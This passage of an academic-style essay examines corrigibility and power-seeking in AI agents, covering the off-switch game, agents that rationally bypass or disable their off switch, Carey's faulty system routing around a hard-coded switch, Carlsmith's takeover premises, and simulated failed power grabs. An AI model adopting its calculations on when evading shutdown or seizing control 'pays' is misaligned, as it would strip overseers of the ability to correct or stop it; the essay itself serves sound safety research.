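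A commenter in the forum discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively ...* expects developers to make AI systems work on improving AI as soon as they can, and thinks this has in some ways already started. Salib believes AI systems could cooperate to resist such pressure. But as long as people decide what gets built, continued progress shows little about what the systems themselves would prefer.

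### Agents without a settled objective

A system can't translate or protect its objective if it doesn't have a stable one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they act in ways that don't serve any goal. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

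Bias is the distance between the target and the model's average result. Variance measures how widely individual results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose errors are all inconsistent.

Suppose an agent controls the fork gate in ten runs, and sends the meltwater down the canal in six of them and down the stream in four. The reservoir ends at 90 in the canal runs and at 60 in the stream runs, with an average of 78. If the target is 90, the squared bias is 12², or 144, and the variance is 216. The error is therefore 360, and the error-incoherence is 216/360, or 60%. The stream agent ends at 60 every time, so its error is 900 and its error-incoherence is zero.

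Hägele and colleagues applied such measures to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems from real software projects, and questions about the models' own attitudes, such as those toward self-preservation. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

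In all the tasks, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Such questions are also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning or number of actions. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although both groups did about equally well.

Size had mixed effects. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, their errors were as incoherent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the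 networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They give two theoretical reasons. The first is that very few of the possible systems that act step by step behave as though they were optimising a fixed objective. The second is that random deviations build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. The first reason is weak by itself, because developers train systems to complete tasks rather than picking them at random.

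The study also surveyed 15 people. Four listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are a few people's impressions, and contradictions may be easier to notice in a government than in an ant.

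A more important limitation here is that the measure does not distinguish a consistent false belief from a consistently pursued wrong goal. The stream agent and the gauge agent with its basin gate can both leave the town with 60 every time, which would give them identical scores. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a science question probably has a false belief rather than a misaligned goal.

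High error-incoherence isn't always bad, either. On a single pass-or-fail test, it equals the success rate. If the agent at the fork took the canal in nine runs out of ten, its error-incoherence would rise to 90% even though the town would get more water. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have less error but more incoherence. Part of the trend with size could mean only that larger models stop making consistent mistakes first. This doesn't explain the difference between long and short attempts, which had similar success rates.

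The tasks also had clear targets, which the researchers considered correct. The researchers worry that if designers specify the wrong objective, the resulting bias will become the main source of error as models grow more capable and their other errors shrink. The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that AI systems can pursue something persistently, although we can't tell from one incident how common this is.

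To judge whether an incoherent agent achieves its objective, we must first decide what counts as its objective. Hägele and colleagues use the target of the task, so they measure whether the model does what someone else wants. We could instead infer the objective from what the agent does most often. We might then say that the agent that takes the canal in six runs out of ten wants a full reservoir and fails in the other four. If its choices were spread evenly across every gate in the valley, there would be no such pattern, and it would make little sense to ask whether it got what it wanted.

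When an agent's attempts follow a pattern, combining several of them can reveal it. In the study, averaging the answers from several attempts divided the variance by the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. But this works only if the attempts come before the action. Ten runs of the agent could vote on where to send the meltwater, and the canal would get the most votes, whereas a single run that opens the wrong gate loses the season's water. The reservoir reaches 90 every year if somebody else keeps the gate turned to the canal, but averages 78 if the agent controls the gate by itself, even when its map is correct and it usually does the right thing.

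## Agents that treat their objective as uncertain

The gauge agent is certain of its objective, so it has no reason to leave control of the basin gate to the town. Suppose instead that it wants whatever the town wants and treats "raise the reading" as the engineers' imperfect attempt to describe this. It might then do better by leaving some decisions to people, even though it would give up power.

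*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that agents treat a stated reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. If the engineers wrote the objective before anyone could work the basin gate, the reading and the water had always risen together, so the town could have wanted either one. Let $q$ be the agent's probability that the town really wants a high reading. Filling the basin is worth 100 if it does and 60 if it wants water, so the expected value is $60+40q$. The canal is worth 90 either way, so the agent prefers it when $q$ is below 0.75. If the agent plans for the worst case, it prefers the canal whenever it has any doubt, because the canal's worst result is 90 and the basin's is 60. The agents in the paper also plan cautiously, and the experiments suggest that this can reduce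 the side effects of a badly written reward.

### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and an AI agent share the person's reward function, but the agent doesn't initially know what it is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues formally defined such games in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). (Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's reward function from their behaviour.) *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the three principles behind assistance games: the agent's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

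Both players want the same thing, so the person has a reason to teach the agent her objective and the agent has a reason to learn it. The 2016 paper proves that acting exactly as she would alone is not the person's best strategy, since other actions may teach the agent more.

The agent begins with a *prior*, a probability for each reward function the person might have. The number of possible reward functions can be enormous. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents a method for solving assistance games and applies it in an environment similar to the building game Minecraft, with about $10^{400}$ possible goals.

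### The off-switch game

The simplest assistance game concerns a single decision. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give an agent three choices. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the agent leaves her the off switch and she always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one. This yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, which is 4 more than acting at once.

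If the person misjudges the action at rate $e$, whether it is good or bad, deferring yields

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10-0.4\,e\times 10=6-10e$$

Deferring and acting are both worth 2 when $e=0.4$. If $e$ is higher, the agent does better to bypass her. More generally, an agent that gives the good outcome a probability of $p$ expects $20p-10$ from acting and $10(p-e)$ from deferring. Deferring is better when $e<1-p$, that is, when the person is less likely to misjudge the action than the action is to be bad.

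Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. As with free information in general, the agent gains because it can respond to what it learns. If the person decided by coin toss, the agent would learn nothing, and deferring would yield only 1, half of what acting yields.

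People make mistakes, but perhaps fewer when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who allows an action of value $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta=10$, the person misjudges an action worth 10 or −10 about 27% of the time, but one worth 30 or −30 only about 5% of the time. Some people shouldn't have the switch at all, such as a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, because the toddler would be a poor judge of the driving and the car has fairly good information about what it should do.

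The result holds only if the agent already wants what the person wants, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes building such an agent as a difficult open problem. The original gauge agent would treat an engineer reaching for the off switch as an obstacle.

### When the agent has information of its own

The person in the basic game knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values:

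| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it averages 2. Always asking therefore averages 1 overall. The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. So even an agent that shares the objective of a perfectly rational person can have a reason to act without asking her.

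If the agent could tell her which code it had, she could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Partial remedies, however, may make the agent defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent asks about both kinds of code when the person knows only the first digit of her version. When she knows the full number, the best arrangement is for the agent to run one kind without asking and ask only about the other. She can then infer from a question which kind the agent has, and because she knows her exact version, she can approve the code only on the right ones. This raises the average from 1 to 1.33.

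In these examples, the person gains by assumption whenever the agent bypasses her. Garber and colleagues still consider the results a warning, because a model's payoffs may not capture everything a person cares about.

An agent may have other ways of learning what the person wants. If she errs 10% of the time, deferring to her yields 5 in the original game. Suppose the agent could disable the switch, study her behaviour, and then reach a verdict that is wrong only 5% of the time. That would yield 5.5, so it would disable the switch. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this as an obstacle to using uncertainty to make agents obedient, since an uncertain agent may prefer learning from people to letting them shut it down. If the agent's verdicts are as good as it believes, the person benefits. If they are no better than a coin toss, the average yield is 1 and she can no longer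 stop the agent.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* questions two further assumptions, that the game lasts one round and that asking is free. Even if the person judges perfectly, the agent in the example should act without asking if asking takes up more than 4 units' worth of her time. If more rounds follow, an agent that is shut down also loses later chances to learn and help. Suppose the agent's future help is worth $F$, but the person judges only the current action. Acting then yields $2+F$ and deferring yields $6+0.6F$, so the agent should bypass her when $F$ is above 10. An agent that overestimates $F$ will bypass her in some cases where it should defer.

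### Too much confidence and too little

So far the agent's probability of 0.6 has been correct. In the table, the real probability is still 0.6 and the person's error rate is 10%, but the agent's estimate of the probability varies.

| Agent's probability of +10 | Expects from acting | Expects from deferring | Its choice | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −9 | −0.5 | Switches itself off | 0 |
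| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | Defers | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | Defers | 5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | Acts | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | Acts | 2 |

An agent that is wrongly certain of +10 sees nothing to gain from deferring. It would be indifferent between acting and deferring if the person never erred, and it prefers to act if she might err. But an agent doesn't need an exact probability, since any belief between 0.1 and 0.9 leads it to defer.

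Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, so designers who exaggerate an agent's doubts to make it defer risk making it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating its doubts reduced that value more when it had more actions to choose from. Deference is therefore likely to be harder to secure this way from an agent with many options.

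In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows that even a small rate of human error can remove an agent's incentive to defer to a human. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth $40.5-41\epsilon$, so Rob does better to book without asking once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. The threshold is low because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average, while a correct one saves only 5.

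Rob's decision seems reasonable if his prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game appealed to designers partly because it seemed to offer a way to get deference without writing down the right reward function. Neth objects that if people's answers can mislead the agent, its deference depends on its prior, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to specify. He accepts that an agent might still defer most of the time, but that may not be enough when an act is irreversible, such as a climate intervention that permanently turns the sky orange.

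Neth also doubts that agents will always value learning. The theorem on free information requires an agent to update its probabilities exactly, which takes an impractical amount of computation. A sensible agent would allow for faults in its own updating, and can therefore sometimes rationally refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can also rationally refuse it at times, because evidence may mislead it.

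Deferring gives an agent information but takes away control, and Neth points out that an agent could get the information without giving up control. An agent that could hear the person's verdict and then do as it liked would never expect to do worse than by deferring. In the example, an agent with the correct probability of 0.6 would follow her verdict even if it could overrule her, so it would average 5 either way. The agent that is certain of +10 would attribute any refusal to human error and act anyway, averaging 2. It would average 5 if it could not overrule her.

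The agent that gains from the loss of control itself is the mistaken one, which sees no reason to accept that loss. When an agent recognizes that it may be wrong, having less control can serve its objective better, but only if its uncertainty roughly matches its real chance of error.

### Possibilities the agent leaves out

Besides assigning inaccurate probabilities, an agent may fail to consider the truth at all. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study an agent that receives a series of orders and can disobey them. It infers the person's preferences from all her orders so far and does what seems best by those preferences. If its model is correct, it does at least as well on average as an agent that obeys every order, and does better if the person sometimes errs. For instance, after fifty orders to use the canal, it might rightly treat one order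 to use the stream as a mistake.

This advantage can disappear if the agent's model omits something the person cares about. Suppose the agent assumes that the town cares only about the gauge reading, but isn't sure whether the town wants it high or low. It can leave the gates shut for a reading of 60, use the canal for 90, or fill the basin for 100. The town orders the canal. The basin gives a higher reading and the shut gates give a lower one, so no preference the agent can represent makes the canal best. The agent therefore won't obey the order, however often the town repeats it. If its model also included the amount of water in the reservoir, the order would make sense.

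Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Agents whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Agents whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with a correct model, and still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving an agent too many features rather than too few. They also tested an agent that obeyed its first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain them. If too many orders didn't fit the model, the agent kept obeying. This helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

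*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an agent with a flawed world model can pass this test and still take the wrong action. Suppose an agent can't tell the canal gate from the stream gate and records both as "the gate". It watches the engineers open the canal gate every day and correctly predicts each time that they will open "the gate", so it passes the test. It then takes over and opens the stream gate.

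Carey's main example concerns a programming error. A system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The system has the correct prior over $\theta$, but in one case in ten a programmer has reversed a sign, so the system values the risky action at $2+52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty system is uncertain about the person's preferences, as the theory recommends, but it would choose the risky action whatever it learned about $\theta$, so it treats any order to do otherwise as a mistake. When $\theta$ is 1, the real result is −50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in all the other cases.

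Adding an off switch that the system may choose to obey doesn't change the outcome, because the faulty system concludes that it has no reason to obey. The theorems about deference don't apply here because they require an agent that draws correct conclusions from what the person does. If the engineers instead hard-code the system to stop on command, the person can order the safe action and then shut the system down if it disobeys. She gets 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9.

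A hard-coded switch works only if the system can't avoid situations where someone could press it. In Carey's example, a faulty system that could take another route did so. Rewarding the system for shutting down didn't solve the problem, because a large enough reward made the working system shut down too. Making the system indifferent between shutting down and continuing failed as soon as it could gain anything by going round the switch, for example by putting the switch's parts to other uses. Carey would prefer a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that stops the system even if its prior, its reward function and its list of possible actions are all wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module. He thinks such a design is feasible, but designers have to rule out more ways round the module when a faulty system has more access.

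## What the argument from power-seeking requires

Carey's faulty system bypasses its off switch because it expects to achieve more of its objective that way. The best-known argument for expecting an AI catastrophe applies the same reasoning to power in general. If capable systems with bad objectives expect power to help them, some of them will try to take it from people. This argument depends much less than one might think on those expectations being true.

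### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith stated the argument in 2021 as six claims about the world by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and persuasion, and that also plan and have "strategic awareness".
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
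3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and will do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
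6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

He put the probability of the first claim at about 65% and of all six being true at about 5%. In 2022 he raised the latter to more than 10%. He describes the original 5% estimate as subjective and highly unstable.

A system has strategic awareness if it plans with models that represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Roughly, it could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The Go program AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

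Premises 3 and 4 rest on a version of instrumental convergence. Carlsmith expects that if a strategically aware planner misbehaves in pursuit of a bad objective, it would by default also seek power in some circumstances. He gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objective, supplies only one of them during certain storms. This may be very harmful, but the system isn't seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out how to supply that one town, or resisted when engineers tried to take the grid away from it.

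Carlsmith also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI systems to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Neither team was rewarded for touching the blocks and ramps in the world, but the systems learned strategies that depended on controlling them. Carlsmith notes that it is unclear how much planning was involved. The blocks were also useful to the teams, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would seek resources that are of no use to them.

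The argument doesn't easily cover mistaken agents, because Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A system that tries to make money on the stock market but loses it because it misjudged a share price isn't misaligned. A stream agent that seizes the fork gate isn't misaligned either, because its objective is the same as the town's. Its power grab therefore falls outside premises 3 and 4, however much water the town loses. Carlsmith admits that bad objectives are hard to distinguish from other faults, and suggests that one could drop the distinction if necessary and consider catastrophic behaviour whatever its source. That seems better here, because people can also lose control to a mistaken agent.

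### Pursuing, acquiring, using and harming

The later premises are easier to assess if one separates four things an agent might do.

| Step | What the agent must be right about | What it can be wrong about |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues power | Nothing | Whether power would help, and its chances of getting any |
| It acquires power | How to gain that power | What the power would do for its objective |
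| It uses power to achieve its objective | What its actions would lead to | Matters that don't affect its plans |
| It harms people | Nothing | Anything |

If the stream agent sets out to get the fork gate, it does so because of its false belief. With a correct map, it would expect 90 units of water no matter who worked the gate, so it would have no reason to want the gate. To get it, the agent needs to know things unrelated to water, such as who sits on the council and what would persuade them, and it may know these perfectly. Its false belief doesn't hinder it until it has the gate and sends the meltwater into the river.

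Strategic awareness covers much of what an agent needs to acquire power but only part of what it needs to use it. An agent might know as well as any engineer what control of a power station would let it do, and still be wrong about whether doing it would serve its objective. (If people simply hand over the controls, an agent can acquire power without strategic awareness.)

None of the six premises requires an agent to achieve its objective. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates them as separate claims, including that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power "in order to achieve their goals". That phrase explains why the systems seek power. The claims that follow are about human disempowerment and existential catastrophe, and the goals don't come up again.

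Premise 5 does require permanence. If an agent holds the gate for a week and then loses it because it forgot about the manual override, the town is back in charge. So an agent has to be right about how to keep power, unless it does damage that people can't undo, such as accidentally poisoning the whole valley.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Thorstad is sure that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

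He argues that the case for catastrophe needs a third, much stronger claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: many agents would probably pursue these things so far that humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power if they succeeded.

False beliefs also weaken the connection between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, since an agent may overlook something useful or pursue something useless. An argument that power wouldn't help most agents therefore doesn't show that they won't seek it, unless they know it wouldn't help.

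Gallow draws a similar distinction between what would help an agent and what the agent is likely to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. He asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, "Sia", whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Given any two plans, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. He finds only three biases. She leans towards acts that leave less to chance and towards choices that lead to further choices, and in many simple decisions she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.

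These biases can be weak. In one of his illustrations, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. He also warns that a more likely choice can still be unlikely. Someone who has to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to say it. A bias towards further choices can also work against survival. If Sia can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, where surviving means facing the same choice again, she leans towards roulette.

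A commenter on the draft objects that comparing pairs of plans misses the kind of convergence that matters. Here is a shorter example than the commenter's. Suppose an agent can raise or lower a reservoir by 3 units, or spend its first step improving the pump and then raise or lower the level by 20. Half of the possible agents want the water as high as possible, and half want it as low as possible. For any two of the four plans, half of the agents prefer one and half prefer the other, as in Gallow's result. Yet every agent's best plan begins with improving the pump.

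Gallow replied that two biases compete in the commenter's example. More plans include the improvement, but those plans leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. Neither bias applies to the pump, because every result is certain and there are two plans of each kind. The convergence comes from the agents' goals. Gallow assumes that we can't infer how much an agent likes one outcome from how much it likes another, whereas each of these agents either likes every extra unit or dislikes every extra unit. Many real objectives probably have some such pattern. But the goals must also require more than the old pump can do, so an agent that wanted exactly 2 more units would leave the pump alone.

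In a later essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. He lists what an agent needs before it will seek power in the worrying way. It must make plans, act on them consistently, and include seizing power among the options it considers. It must also care about the consequences of its actions over a long enough period to gain the power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code might not have time to steal computing power, however useful it would be. He thinks existing AI agents meet many of these conditions.

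He is less sure of the last condition, that seizing power must look better to the agent than its best alternative. He gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and thinks she has an even chance of ending up with about $10 million and a life on the run. Her choice depends on how much she wants that outcome, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she dislikes the prospect of failure, and how happy she is in her job.

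Suppose success is worth 100 to her, after subtracting the burden of achieving it, failure is worth 0, and her job is worth 60. She will try only if she thinks her chance of success is above 60%, so an even chance isn't enough. Her decision depends on her *estimate* of that chance, and the real chance affects only the outcome if she tries.

### Agents that choose badly

The theorems of Turner and colleagues on power-seeking concern optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to a much wider class of decision-makers, including some that make mistakes. Roughly, a decision-maker is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if changing some parameter, such as its utility function, can redirect it from the first set to the second. One of the paper's examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and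 picks outcome A if the number is 1 and outcome B otherwise. Changing the number from 1 to any other redirects the rule from A to B. A rule that always picks A isn't retargetable.

The first rule has no goal and makes no plans, but it picks B at five of its six settings. The same kind of counting explains the general result. If a swap of parameters turns every setting that leads to A into a different setting that leads to B, at least as many settings lead to B as to A. When B contains more outcomes than A, several such swaps usually exist, so most settings lead to B. An agent that stays alive can reach more outcomes than one that dies, so retargetable agents tend to stay alive. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, describes retargetable decision-makers that range from optimal to random.

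This result is about what agents pursue and doesn't imply that they benefit from it. For example, suppose the robot whose world model swaps the controls for "stay" and "move" can choose between the dead end and the free pair of rooms. If it chooses the pair, it always ends up in the worse of the two rooms. The rooms have random values as before, and only the room where the robot settles matters.

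The robot enters the pair whenever it contains the best of the three rooms, which is true for two thirds of the robot's possible goals. A robot with a correct model would do the same. In these cases the mistaken robot expects 0.75 on average but gets 0.375. The dead end would also have given it 0.375 on average, so it gains nothing from the extra options.

Thorstad objects that the original theorem predicts agents will avoid shutdown partly because it counts shutdown as a single state. He imagines replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If there are four active states and one shutdown state, shutdown has a 20% chance of ranking first under a random goal. If 96 Dreamland states replace the shutdown state, the chance that one of them ranks first rises to 96%.

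If counting states predicts what real agents will do, developers could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent might instead recognize that Dreamland's states are all roughly equivalent, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its preferences.

Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about an agent from what would happen under most rearrangements of its values. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't mere luck that he values helping her more. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more rearrangements that would make him a criminal, but hardly makes him more likely to become one.

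This is a good reason not to treat "most settings" as "most agents that people will build". The retargetability of training procedures partly answers this objection. Turner warns in his thesis that highly retargetable training procedures may eventually produce agents that seek power over people. If developers can aim a procedure at almost any goal, the procedure itself doesn't rule out goals that give an agent reason to seek power. But developers don't choose goals at random, and we can't use the theorem to predict which goals their systems will end up with.

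### How much power, and over what

Levinstein and Rushing expect capable agents to prepare for setbacks, but doubt that this will generally lead them to seize resources that people need. An agent whose goal is to calculate the digits of π could try to capture chip factories, but it might do better to maintain an economy that can produce chips, improve them and survive environmental damage. Or it might seed the galaxy with hardy microbes engineered to do the calculation. They think we should be agnostic about whether an agent will seek power unless we know its goal and how it could robustly achieve it. They put the probability that an advanced system will seek power in an existentially threatening way at about 25%.

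The argument for expecting restraint depends on the agent judging fairly accurately how its plans might go wrong. An agent that underestimates how much a chip factory depends on its staff and suppliers may seize one when it would have done better to trade. Another agent may overestimate the danger of a takeover that would have served it well. As an agent's world model gets worse, this argument gets weaker, although that alone isn't a reason to expect aggression.

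Tarsney concludes that power may be of little help in predicting what agents will do in a world like ours. Nobody here can hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking power is risky and closes off other options, such as a quiet private life. Agents with a good chance of *absolute* power are easier to predict, because no other position has a higher expected utility. Near-absolute power is nearly as good, so most agents that maximise expected utility will be tempted by it unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it would require too great a sacrifice.

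Carlsmith similarly concludes that an agent needs only a slight reason to prefer ruling the world if it can take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an agent needn't worry about failing, and it can probably find a route that doesn't involve anything it objects to. Both arguments concern what the agent can really do, but the agent chooses based on what it *thinks* it can do. An agent that wrongly believes it can easily gain near-absolute power will be just as tempted as one that really can.

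Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power for itself must take it from others. He finds it plausible that this happens at least to some extent when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Thorstad holds that a misaligned agent would disempower humanity only if it were badly misaligned. It might care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that a feasible amount of success would outweigh everything people lost. Both are faults in the agent's values, but an agent with a false world model might care about people as much as it should and still take power because it wrongly believes they will be better off.

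### Two tempting inferences

A false world model makes an agent safe if its errors prevent it from acquiring power, or from seeing any use for it, and if a failed attempt does little damage. It doesn't make the agent safe if the errors are confined to other subjects. For example, an agent that is wrong about how rivers behave may still know how to gain power over a council.

Training may even favour that combination. The theorems about capable agents imply accurate world models only for what an agent's tasks depend on. An agent can practise making money or gaining access to a computer many times and soon find out whether it succeeded, but it can't practise running a country. A trained agent may therefore understand how to acquire power much better than it understands the effects of having a lot of it. This is a conjecture, since nobody has compared the two kinds of accuracy.

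The opposite inference is that a powerful agent will achieve its objective because power is useful. Levinstein and Rushing's outline of the case for AI risk includes the premise that intelligent AI systems with goals would be extremely effective at pursuing them. This premise is stronger than the case needs. For people to lose control, AI systems have to be effective at gaining power, but they could still fail to achieve any of the goals they sought it for.

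Carlsmith writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Taken strictly, this would mean that the fork gate gives the stream agent no power, since it only makes the agent's results worse, even though the town would still have lost the gate. One of Carlsmith's footnotes describes a similar failure. Bob, who wants as many paperclips as possible, builds Fred, who wants the same. In some circumstances, Fred's efforts to maximise paperclips would minimise them or kill Bob, yet Fred would still count as fully aligned with Bob. A paperclip maximiser that ruled the world with a false world model may leave neither people nor paperclips, though people often picture such a world as full of paperclips.

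### Attempts that fail

If agents misjudge their chances, some will try to gain power too soon. For example, suppose many agents face the employee's choice, so each tries if it puts its chance of success above 60%. Some know the real chance. The others' estimates are normally distributed around it, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| Real chance of success | Accurate agents that try | Mistaken agents that try | Mistaken agents that try and fail | Mistaken agents that try and succeed |
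|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 2% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 31% | 15% | 15% |
| 80% | 100% | 84% | 17% | 67% |

When the real chance of success is 20%, only agents that greatly overestimate it try, and four in five of them fail. When it is 80%, errors make attempts rarer, because some agents underestimate their chances and hold back. If AI agents' real chances rise over the years, such errors would make the first attempts happen sooner, and most of the earliest attempts would fail. Some would succeed, however, even though agents with accurate estimates would not have tried at that point.

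We don't know whether real agents' errors are like this. If the mistaken agents underestimated their chances by 20 points on average, the share that tried when their real chance was 50% would fall from 31% to 7%. The table also treats agents' errors as independent, but copies of one model would probably make the same error, so nearly all of them might try, or nearly none.

A failed attempt also doesn't prove that an agent misjudged its chances. If the alternative to seizing power were worth only 10 to the agent instead of 60, it would try at any chance above 10%. If the real chance were 20%, an agent with perfectly accurate beliefs would try, and would fail four times out of five. Tarsney thinks the most interesting thing to calculate is the probability that an agent would seek power despite poor odds and severe consequences for failure, but says that this requires well-founded assumptions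 about the agent's goals and circumstances, which nobody yet has.

Failed attempts to gain power can do serious harm. An agent that breaks into a dam's control system and crashes it could flood the valley without ever controlling a gate. Premise 4 sets a threshold for damage, so failed attempts could meet it. Premise 5 is harder for them to satisfy, because a failed attempt would have to permanently disempower people.

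Failures might also warn people while there is still time to act. The attack on Hugging Face led to outside investigations, though it wasn't simply a failure, since the agents did get into its systems. How much a warning helps depends on what developers change in response. If they retrain an agent whenever they catch it trying to seize power, it may lose its interest in power, or it may only learn to estimate its chances of success better and wait until they exceed 60%. Which would happen is also conjecture, and the two agents would behave the same way as long as the real chance of success stayed low.
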